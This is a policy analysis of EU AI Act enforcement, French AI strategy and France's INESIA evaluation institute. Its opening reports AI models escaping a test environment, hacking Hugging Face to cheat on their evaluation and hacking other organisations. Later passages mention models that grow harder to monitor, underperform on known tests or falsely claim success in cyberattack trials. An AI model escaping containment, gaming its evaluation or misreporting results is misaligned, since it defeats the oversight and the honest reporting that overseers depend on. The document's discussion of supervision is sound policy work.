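In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, including its flagship, Sol, in what it believed was a secure environment. According to Stan, the models exploited a flaw in another company's software that the company had not yet discovered. This gave them access to the internet, where they hacked into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on their evaluation. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests.

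The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv, without naming companies, that it had sent requests for information to some developers of the "most advanced" models, but not all, because it was already in close contact with several. The questions covered how the companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

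By October the Commission was pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, based on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

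In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of the model's reasoning as harder and less reliable than before. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its good behaviour as the main safeguard, while saying that it would not accept any further loss.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against either company.

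The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, since it requires providers to assess risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so OpenAI could hardly rely on it for Sol if it was already selling that model in the EU when it ran the tests.

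*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This is a weaker argument against the companies than it looks, even though their models got loose on the internet. The Act defines such testing as a planned, temporary trial outside the laboratory with human participants, and nobody planned for these models to get out.

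A company could also argue that it cannot be fined for the break-ins because both sets took place before 2 August 2026, when the article on fines began to apply. The duties themselves already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case if a failure continued after that date, for instance because a company went on using a risk assessment that the escape had proved wrong. The Commission's questions about what the companies have changed since the incidents would help to establish this.

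### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in policing, courts and schools, and AI built into products such as industrial machinery. It did not change the rules for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers over them.

| Rule | Original date | Date under the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas such as policing and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
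| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI that produces child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to Forkast. It extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and to systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT as well as the model behind it. This spares OpenAI from dealing with 27 national authorities, but the Office must divide its attention between catastrophic risks and matters such as whether a chatbot tells users that it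 is a machine.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies need these standards to know what the high-risk rules require in practice. The Commission also said that simpler rules would save businesses billions of euros and encourage innovation. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, supports the first reason. It found slow progress on standards and guidelines, and delays in setting up national authorities. The number of authorities will also vary between countries. Poland has chosen a single one, while France plans to involve 14 bodies, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*.

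In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop" for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. They complained of "unclear, overlapping" rules. Civil society groups replied within a week in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The companies eventually got a delay of only 16 months for the sensitive uses, a year for regulated products and none for general-purpose models.

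The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit organisation in Paris, disputed the argument about standards. Its *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* pointed out that Article 41 of the Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" to fill the gap. The Commission could reply that these also take time to write, and that companies would have had to adapt twice. CeSIA also feared that the delay would set a precedent and encourage further requests to loosen the Act. The frontier rules would be an obvious target, since the chief executives had already asked for a pause on them.

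CeSIA also objected to the original proposal, which would have let a provider decide that its system was not high-risk without recording the decision in the EU's public database. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and kept the registration. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, forty rights groups still complained that the database would no longer show why a provider had exempted itself or in which countries it sold the system. They also objected that the Commission had not assessed the law's impact, that bodies protecting fundamental rights would find it harder to get documents directly from companies, and that Parliament's version weakened safeguards for medical AI. Leaving out the reasons for exemptions seems a real loss, because outsiders can see that a company claimed an exemption but cannot judge whether it deserved one.

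### More staff and a harder line

Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. According to Christoph, it recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The comparable figure today is the 36 to 40 people in the Office's safety unit, since the Office's total staff of about 160 also does other work.

A rough calculation suggests what so many people might do. Suppose ten providers each submit two Model Reports a year, and each report covers the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must examine. That makes 80 risk analyses. If two specialists each spend 20 working days checking each analysis on paper, the work takes 3,200 days, or 16 people working 200 days a year. If the Office also wants to repeat the company's main tests, and this takes four people 40 days each per analysis, it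 needs another 64 people. The total of 80 is about twice the size of the present unit, and it doesn't include staff to investigate incidents, answer whistleblowers or write guidance. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the present unit has enough staff to read what companies submit, but not to check routinely whether it is true.

In November 2026, Pour Demain, CeSIA and The Future Society, another AI policy organisation, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of state and government, who meet as the European Council. Uuk lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper among those who joined them. They ask the leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its information requests with evaluations, withdrawal from the market and fines where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers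 declare about compute and test results, and to support the international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

The signatories argue that the scale of the risk changed in 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos and other new models acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and AI systems outside human control attacked European computers. They are more definite about these attacks than the Commission, which was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

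The letter went to the European Council, which does not run the AI Office and cannot open an investigation. But the national leaders who sit on the Council have a large say in the EU's long-term budget, and so in whether the Office can afford another hundred specialists. They can also assure the Commission that they would support it in a dispute with Washington. An earlier letter, which Russell and Yoshua Bengio also signed according to the research centre CERNAI, was addressed to the Commission.

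The demand for the full range of powers does not have to mean early fines. According to Christoph, after the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined none of them in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously. An investigation of OpenAI that ended in binding commitments could have a similar effect. If the Commission asked questions and then did nothing with the answers, companies would learn that they need not take the rules seriously.

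### How officials could check a company's claims

The AI Office relies heavily on what providers report about themselves, including how much compute they used. Officials could check that figure against the number of chips a company used and how long they ran. In the earlier example, training a model with 400 billion parameters takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If its developer declared only 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold for systemic risk, the declared run would last 16 days on the same 16,000 chips, while the real one would last 65. Officials could detect the difference from rental invoices and the computers' logs.

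Electricity use provides a second check. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.2 kilowatts, the cluster uses about 7.5 gigawatt-hours in 16 days and 30 in 65. A company may have an innocent explanation for the gap, such as failed runs or experiments on other models, but it would have to document that explanation. The harder problem is that information requests under Article 91 go to the model's provider, so officials would see only the invoices the company chose to show them, unless the data centre or electricity supplier agreed to confirm the figures. A developer that owns its data centres has no rental invoices to show.

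Officials could check a company's test results by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose a company reports that its model solves 20% of a set of difficult laboratory problems, and the AI Office runs 100 of them and gets 35%. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. The company may have tested an older version or made too little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Officials would also need some problems that the company had never seen, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test the developer has already seen. They could confirm that they were testing the model on sale by checking its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them.

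Some important choices would pass all these checks. Martino Lena gives the example of a model that refuses a dangerous request during a test of its abilities. OpenAI counted refusals by GPT-6 Astra as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 100, fails 50 and refuses 20, its score is 50% by OpenAI's method and 30% if refusals count as failures. A company with a risk tier set at 40% would have to add safeguards under OpenAI's method but not under the other, although nobody has misreported anything.

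She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where companies have to make such choices. Each provider would state what it decided and why, and officials could compare the answers and question providers whose answers are unusual. She does not want the Office to prescribe the answers. This looks cheap and useful, and the next revision of the Code could include it. It would do little about a company that lies, so checks on compute and test results would still be needed.

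Martino Lena reports that Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Such a team could watch tests as they happened and learn of an escape on the same day. But the AI Act provides for requests and evaluations, not permanent inspectors, so a company would probably have to agree to host them. Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff for years may also come to share the company's views.

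### The case against closer supervision

The chief executives who wanted a pause argued that the rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, and supervision is indeed a greater burden on smaller companies. An inspection that occupies ten people for two months hardly affects Google, but at Mistral those ten may be a large part of the safety team. The Commission could reduce this problem by first inspecting the companies with the riskiest models, which would usually be American.

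Inspections also create security risks. Each official with access to a model's source code or a company's most dangerous test results gives spies another person to approach and hackers another account to steal. Officials could do the most sensitive work on the company's own computers and take away only their conclusions, but this costs more and makes them dependent on the company for equipment.

Another objection is that the science is too immature for official tests to mean much. Testing cannot yet show that a model would never try to escape, and an EU inspection that found no problem might reassure people more than it should. This is a good reason for the AI Office not to certify models as safe, but a weaker reason not to check specific factual claims, such as how long a training run lasted or whether a company ran a test it reported.

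Some of the companies' cooperation is voluntary, and tougher enforcement could reduce it. Engineers may speak frankly in an informal dialogue, but in an investigation lawyers review every answer. The Commission would also have to compete for a very small number of qualified evaluators, many of whom could earn more at the companies they would inspect. However, the AI Office sought voluntary cooperation from OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins, and it did not find answers to its questions in the documents it received.

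Finally, almost every company the Commission might fine or ban is American. McNeil notes that earlier EU fines on American technology firms have annoyed President Trump, and his government could respond to new ones with tariffs. The companies could also release their best models later in Europe, or not at all. Either response would hurt European businesses that had no part in the dispute, and they could not simply switch to a European model of the same quality.

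## The French AI Commission's report of 2024 and its critics

In March 2024, the French AI Commission, a group of experts, delivered a national plan for AI that asked for about €5 billion of public money a year and treated the most extreme risks as hypothetical. While the commission was drafting the plan, French negotiators in Brussels were arguing against the duties that the AI Office now enforces against OpenAI and Anthropic. France was one of the governments that tried to keep these duties out of the AI Act, and they nearly succeeded.

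### France against binding rules for models

In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for binding duties on developers of "foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose models. In November, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no fines, at least at first.

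The governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses. A language model does little harm writing advertisements but can do a lot choosing between job applicants. They also feared that European start-ups would struggle with costs that American companies could easily afford. But some dangers come with the model, whatever its use. A firm that builds a customer service chatbot on someone else's model has to rely on the developer to test whether the model could help design a pathogen, and to remove that ability if it exists.

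The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, well over the 35% needed to block a law, so one more government would have been enough to stop the Act.

Critics blamed Mistral AI, which Arthur Mensch and two other French researchers had founded that spring, for the government's position. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder, and he campaigned publicly against strict rules for models. Mistral's interests coincided with the government's position, but that does not prove that the company dictated it, since French governments have wanted a national technology champion for decades, and Italy took the same line without a developer of Mistral's standing. Still, the government changed course abruptly. As recently as April 2023, *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (2023), a paper from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, had credited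 France with being the first country to propose bringing general-purpose AI under the Act.

In the December compromise, negotiators kept the binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a level Mistral had probably not reached. They exempted open-source developers from some of the paperwork and let companies use a code of practice to show compliance, which preserved part of the three governments' idea. President Macron complained within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce, but France voted for the text with the other governments in February 2024. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) describes the French position more gently, as an attempt to reconcile protection with innovation.

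### Who wrote the report

The government set up the commission in September 2023 to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". Its chairs were Anne Bouverot, who heads the board of the École normale supérieure, and Philippe Aghion, an economist of innovation who shared the 2025 Nobel prize. Its members included Mensch, Cédric O, Yann LeCun (then chief AI scientist at Meta) and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, as well as academics, a trade unionist and people from French industry.

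The commission's members sat in a personal capacity. They held 23 plenary sessions and heard some 600 experts and interested parties. Almost 7,000 people answered an online consultation. Most did not expect AI to destroy or devalue their jobs, and the main request was for training. The commission warned that the respondents were not fully representative of the French population. It described its 25 recommendations as a majority consensus, so individual proposals may not have had every member's support.

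### What the commission wanted to buy

The case for the plan was economic. The commission calculated that the United States invested 20 times as much in AI as France, or three to four times as much after allowing for the size of its economy. It estimated that widespread adoption of AI could raise France's annual output by €250 billion to €420 billion after ten years. This gain would come from automating tasks, and the boost to growth would end once every company had adopted the technology. Growth would rise lastingly only if AI also sped up innovation, which the commission thought possible but uncertain.

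The report uses imperial China to show what a country loses by standing aside. Around the middle of the 17th century, Chinese output per person was only 10% to 20% below Britain's or France's. China's rulers then turned against foreign trade and new technology, and two centuries later its output per person was five times lower. This is a reasonable warning against isolation, but it is irrelevant to whether a country that adopts AI enthusiastically should also test the most capable models before release.

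Bouverot picked out seven of the 25 recommendations when she and Aghion appeared before the French parliament's technology assessment office, as OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) records:

- Training and public awareness, from nursery school to courses for people already in work.
- A "France & AI" fund of €10 billion, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion of private capital, mainly from large companies.
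- More computing power, through a joint European order, public guarantees for new computing centres and a tax credit for companies that rent capacity in France.
- Easier use of personal data, above all in health research, where checks afterwards would replace some prior authorisations.
- The use of French cultural archives to train models, with a platform where rights holders could negotiate payment.
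- An "AI exception" that would free public researchers from paperwork and raise their pay.
- A diplomatic initiative for the global governance of AI.

The costed list at the end of the report shows the priorities more clearly.

| Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion |
| Digital tools and AI in public services | €5.5 billion |
| Investment in digital companies | €3.6 billion |
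| Data and AI in health care | €3 billion |
| Use of AI across the economy | €2.6 billion |
| Global governance | €300 million |
| Evaluation of AI systems | €15 million |

The 25 lines total €27.4 billion, or nearly €5.5 billion a year, with about 0.06% of the total going to evaluation. Aghion told parliament that the state had so far committed about €3 billion over eight years. He argued that the extra money was only 0.3% of public spending, and that investment in growth would later help repay the public debt.

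The commission did not expect mass unemployment. It compared 321 French companies that had adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that had not, and found that employment grew faster at the adopters. However, jobs in administration and sales fell at companies that used AI for management or marketing. The commission admitted that adopters might be taking business, and therefore jobs, from their competitors. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only companies that adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. For newer systems, the commission relied on estimates of which tasks AI could perform, which quickly become outdated when the systems improve. It concluded that AI could directly replace about 5% of jobs.

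### A world organisation with companies inside it

The most ambitious proposal was for a World AI Organisation. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission counted about fifty international initiatives and found that none had the resources or the legitimacy to govern AI. A coalition of like-minded countries would found the new body by treaty. It would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, review the science as the IPCC does for climate change, and choose projects of worldwide benefit.

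States and international organisations would hold half the seats. The other half would go to researchers, companies, private bodies working in the general interest, and local territories. If these four groups shared their half equally, companies would have an eighth of the seats. But the commission also suggested that the non-state members could pay half the budget, and companies are the only rich group among them. Companies might therefore have far more influence than an eighth of the seats would give them. The commission foresaw part of this problem and proposed giving the work on standards to a separate body with strong guarantees of impartiality.

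The commission also proposed an international fund for public-interest AI alongside the organisation, with about €500 million a year for free AI services and independent research. Under a "1% AI" scheme, anyone investing heavily in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries. A company with 100,000 chips, for example, would set aside 1,000.

Binding worldwide standards would go further than anything governments agreed to at the summits of 2023 and 2024, and people who worry about catastrophic risk have asked for something similar. But a coalition without the United States and China would bind few of the most important AI companies. The commission offered France as a "point of equilibrium" between the two countries but did not explain what would persuade either to join.

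### What the report says about catastrophic risk

In a chapter titled "Should we be afraid of AI?", the commission answers, "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." Its central claim is that today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity. It sorts the risks into three groups: imperfections such as errors and bias, malicious use, and "systemic" risks. It uses "systemic" more loosely than the AI Act does, to mean risks to society as a whole, such as changes to whole professions and the concentration of advanced AI in a few hands. A diagram also lists "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident", but the commission does not explain either in the accompanying text.

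The commission wrote that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search does. It also wrote that no AI system could yet outdo human intelligence in every task, let alone threaten humanity. It held that such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize" and could not dominate policy. But it thought they warranted vigilance, so it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and spot new risks early.

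In another chapter, the commission did recommend preparing for an AI smarter than people. It expected machines to overtake humans gradually in more and more areas, over an uncertain period. It warned that manipulation could weaken democracy, workers could be displaced, and a few companies could absorb most of the wealth. It did not include loss of control over AI among these risks.

### Did the commission ignore the experts?

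A French critical review of the report, circulated as a draft, accuses the commission of ignoring many AI experts without giving reasons. The report's text supports part of this accusation.

The report does not entirely ignore the risk of human extinction. Its chapter on fear begins with the 2023 statement in which AI experts called that risk a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. However, the commission said the statement had 60 signatories, when it had hundreds, and its footnote cites a different text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a pause in the training of the most powerful systems. The footnote therefore does not show readers who signed the warning about extinction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. LeCun, a member of the commission, has long rejected their fears in public,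 but the chapter does not set out either side of this disagreement, the best known in the field.

The chapter then turns directly to old fears about new technology, such as the belief that the speed of trains would blind their passengers. It also cites, as one sign of public fear, a survey in which 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development. Some old fears were absurd, but the commission itself noted that others were justified, and that railways had serious accidents before the authorities responded. Judging whether the fear of AI is justified requires examining the argument behind it.

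The commission gave a few reasons, but nearly all of them concern the AI of early 2024, and the people who signed the statement were worried about later systems. The claim about biological weapons rests on a single RAND Corporation study, which compared attack plans written by teams with and without the help of language models. The study was good evidence about the models it tested, but it could not show what models would be able to do by 2029, when the commission's five-year plan was to end. The commission's other argument, that superiority will arrive gradually, doesn't settle the matter either, because people can lose control of something gradually.

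The commission's defenders can fairly reply that the government had asked for an industrial strategy, and that in early 2024 there was little direct evidence of AI systems escaping control. Models could not yet work alone for long on a computer, and only two years later did OpenAI's models break out of a test and into Hugging Face. But the commission did look ahead on other subjects. It expected AI assistants to help people with every task by the end of the decade, and Bouverot told parliament that society had noticed the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake. The commission applied that lesson to bias, disinformation and the environment, and could have applied it to loss of control as well.

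The chapter on open models has the same weakness. The commission concluded that open models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. It reasoned that safeguards on closed models can also be circumvented, and that restricting new open models would not help because the abilities people feared were already available in models anyone could download. This argument is persuasive for a model that can do no more than its predecessors, but it fails for the first model with a new and dangerous ability, because that ability has not yet been released and a restriction could still contain it.

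The commission's membership has also led to suspicion that companies wrote the policy to benefit themselves. The commission recommended supporting open AI, and its members included people connected with Meta and Mistral, which the report names as the Western companies that had partly opened their models. Mistral also stood to gain from the tax credit and the fund. Yet the commission called for tougher competition policy, including against the large American companies, and for openness about training data, which developers generally dislike. It also argued that open models benefit the public by letting outsiders inspect the technology and small firms enter the market. The companies' interests did overlap with the recommendations, but the report does not show that those interests decided the outcome. The commission would have been easier to defend if it had included one or two members who took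 catastrophic risk seriously.

### Safety as a reason to invest

Institut Montaigne had offered the government a different plan a year earlier. Milo Rignell, who wrote it, wanted France to compete in AI as much as the commission did, but through safety. He argued that Europe would find it hard to close the gap with the United States and China, but that no laboratory in the world could yet make general-purpose AI reliable. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could not stop their chatbots from making factual errors or behaving in violent and biased ways. Rignell reasoned that whoever solved this problem would have something every user of AI needed.

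Rignell called AI a matter of national security and compared it to nuclear technology because both have civilian and military uses. He also noted that models sometimes develop new abilities suddenly as they get larger, which fits poorly with the commission's later confidence in gradual progress. According to an appendix, leading researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059, and such forecasts had so far greatly underestimated the speed of development.

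His central recommendation was a research programme on safe general-purpose AI with €100 million of public money, modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency that gives small teams considerable freedom. He also proposed a research centre on how to specify human preferences for AI systems, a European project of about €1 billion, and a rule that AI courses receive public funding only if they include a safety module. He wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, and he called for trial audits before the law took effect and a French database of AI safety incidents.

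The commission also thought that Europe should stand out instead of chasing the leaders, but it suggested doing so with AI that uses less energy. Its €15 million for evaluation is less than a sixth of what Rignell wanted for safety research. The two sums were for different things, and some of the billion euros the commission wanted for public AI research might have gone to safety, though it set none aside for that. Still, the figures support the critics on this point, since the capacity to examine the most advanced models made up only about 0.06% of the €27 billion plan.

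The €100 million in Rignell's plan could pay for useful research but not for a place among the leading developers, since private investors had put $92 billion into AI in 2022. The plan also depended on customers paying more for a safer model. Rignell expected European law to create that demand, because foreign companies would have to meet its requirements to sell in the EU. Seven months later, the French government was trying to make those requirements voluntary for the most capable models.

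### From the report to the Paris summit

The commission recommended launching its world organisation at the AI summit that France was due to host. Britain had hosted the first of these summits, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. The commission complained that talk of existential risk had dominated that meeting, and suggested four themes for the French one: AI for the common good, open innovation, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. Safety came last on the list and mainly meant common standards and evaluation methods.

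Macron made Bouverot his special envoy for the meeting, which was held in Paris in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit. Its programme closely followed the commission's themes, so the move away from safety was planned. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government said the declaration did not do enough on national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

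Safety still received some attention. France had just announced INESIA, its evaluation institute, and an international panel led by Bengio had published a long scientific report on the risks of advanced AI in time for the meeting. Governments made no new binding commitments in response to the report.

The commission's own diplomatic proposals had mixed results. Current AI, a foundation that supports AI in the public interest, started with $400 million and the backing of several governments and companies. It resembles the fund the commission had proposed, although the $400 million was a starting sum, not an annual budget. Nobody founded a World AI Organisation. A treaty with binding standards is a long way off, because the American government will not sign even a non-binding declaration.

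### What the state spent

Funding was the part of the plan that depended most directly on the French government. In March 2024 Aghion asked parliament to treat AI as a cause for national unity, like defence. He and Bouverot had no power to make ministers act. When asked who would make sure the recommendations were carried out, Bouverot turned the question back to the members of parliament and wondered whether the commission might review progress every six months.

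France's Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes) examined the national AI strategy in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (November 2025). It put state spending in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, at €1.3 billion, and criticised the patchy monitoring of that money. For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the state planned €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025 it had used only 35% (about €385 million), because most of the programmes started slowly.

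The planned €1.1 billion is less than €370 million a year, about 7% of what the commission asked for. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the commission's total included items such as health data and the modernisation of public services, which ministries may fund from other budgets. Even so, the plan kept yearly spending at about the level Aghion described to parliament in 2024, when the commission wanted roughly 13 times as much.

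The Cour des comptes found successes in the areas that received money. France rose from 13th to fifth place in one international AI index between September 2024 and September 2025 and ranked third for research and training. It had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. The auditors were much more critical of progress outside this group of specialists. Companies that wanted to adopt AI had received very modest support, and schools, universities and the civil service were behind. These were among the commission's main concerns, and it had set aside more than a third of its budget for public services.

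Macron announced a third phase of the strategy at the Paris summit. One of its main aims was to get more companies to use AI. The auditors wanted the government to evaluate the earlier phases properly, since it had launched the second without properly evaluating the first. They also asked for a dedicated secretariat to coordinate the ministries, and listed trust and security among five areas that needed deeper work. Parliament focused mostly on nearer-term problems. At a public hearing on new AI developments in the 2025–26 session, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a speaker for the technology assessment office named jobs, the environment and copyright as the main worries.

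## France's national institute for AI evaluation and security

INESIA is a partnership of four French public bodies that test AI systems and advise the state on their risks. The government opened it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, and INESIA presented its first published results on 7 December 2026. It cannot require a company to hand over a model or stop a model from going on sale. According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), the results reflect a wider ambition. France is far behind the United States and China in building models, the article argues, and hopes to gain influence through AI security instead. In 2023, Milo Rignell had urged the government to take a similar approach.

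### Four members and two supervisors

Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at the research institute Inria, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA has no legal personality and that the state created no new entity. INESIA therefore can't employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name. Its researchers and engineers come from the four members, each with its own speciality:

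- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into networks and how to keep them out.
- Inria, the national institute for computer science, leads the research.
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, works on making results reliable and comparable. LNE (2025) counted more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, from language software to robots.
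- PEReN, a group of digital specialists at the economy ministry, helps regulators examine the algorithms of online platforms.

It is hard to say how many people work for the institute. LNE's AI evaluation department had fifteen engineers and PhDs, according to SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025), a profile of the department's head, but they also work for other clients.

Funding comes partly from France 2030, the state's investment plan. LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria used the plan in September 2026 to launch a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems. This money goes to Inria and is not part of INESIA's budget, although Le Voyer had listed a research programme led by Inria among INESIA's tasks. The sum is close to the €15 million that the French AI Commission wanted for evaluation. It is about a tenth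 of the €130 million for defensive AI in a new government cybersecurity plan, which Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l’IA défensive* (2026) describes.

Two parts of the government steer the institute. The SGDSN coordinates defence and national security and, as Indiplomacy notes, sits under the Prime Minister's office. The DGE is the economy ministry's department for business. The pairing reflects the government's two reasons for creating INESIA, which were national security and getting people to trust AI enough to use it. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), the economy ministry wanted tools to make AI safe for use in medicine, education and industry. Prime Minister François Bayrou's foreword to the national strategy, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), also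 presented the institute as a way to create trust.

The two aims could conflict. The DGE's job is to help French companies grow, and the state's investment bank owns shares in Mistral. If INESIA found that a Mistral model could help someone make a nerve agent, the DGE, one of its two supervisors, would have reasons to want the finding kept quiet. There is no sign that this has happened, but the arrangement offers little protection against it.

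### What INESIA set out to do

Most institutes of this kind study the most advanced models. Le Voyer said that INESIA would cover a much wider field, including the ordinary high-risk systems that the AI Act regulates. It would develop measures and test procedures for Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which require such systems to be accurate, robust, secure and transparent. A hospital buying diagnostic software would then have an agreed way to check the seller's claims.

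Inria also announced a public ranking of language models in French, with LNE, the computing agency GENCI and the company Hugging Face. One of its tests used questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. The ranking is useful to a ministry choosing a chatbot, since most tests are in English, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

By December 2026 the emphasis had shifted to national security. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, its account of the 7 December event, lists four areas of work, all in that field. The AI Omnibus may partly explain the change, because it postponed the high-risk rules and so removed the immediate deadline for test procedures. The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also made cyberattacks by AI a much more pressing subject.

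### Linux, a road tunnel and a forged signature

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published the most detailed results, in a technical report on AI and cybersecurity. In *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, Boero (2026) picks out three subjects: flaws in the Linux kernel, a replica of a road tunnel, and a forged signature.

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers and on every Android phone. An intruder who finds a flaw in it can often turn limited access to a machine into complete control. Its source code is public, so a model can read it and look for mistakes.

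In the replica tunnel, AI models took control of the fans. Fans matter because smoke kills more people in tunnel fires than flames do. The 1999 Mont Blanc tunnel fire killed 39 people. A replica lets researchers test whether a model can get from a computer network to the machinery behind it without putting drivers at risk. Success in the replica doesn't prove that the model could do the same in a working tunnel, where operators might notice and switch to manual control.

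In cybersecurity, a signature is a code that proves who sent a message or wrote a software update. Anyone able to forge one could pass off malicious software as an official update, and thousands of machines might install it automatically.

Boero reports that the models impressed the testers about as much as they stumbled, and that their output still reported successes they had not achieved. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's output and have to check the target itself, for example whether the fans stopped or whether the supposed flaw really gives control of the machine.

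AI models' false claims of success hinder defenders more than attackers, so they are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose a model breaks into a system in only 5% of its attempts and falsely claims success in many of the others. An attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^50), and the false claims waste only a little time. But if volunteers who maintain a piece of software receive 100 AI-written reports of flaws, 80 of them false, and each takes two hours to check, they lose 160 hours on the false ones. An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless it is reported with the resources needed for each attempt and for checking the result.

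According to ANSSI's account of the event, the work started from the observation that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks, which could help defenders find weaknesses quickly. The account does not assess whether AI makes France more or less secure overall. Marchive (2026), in *IA et sécurité*, emphasises the danger that frontier models speed up automated attacks. Both are probably right. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how fast defenders can install fixes, which a test of the models can't measure.

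### Weapons, propaganda and agents

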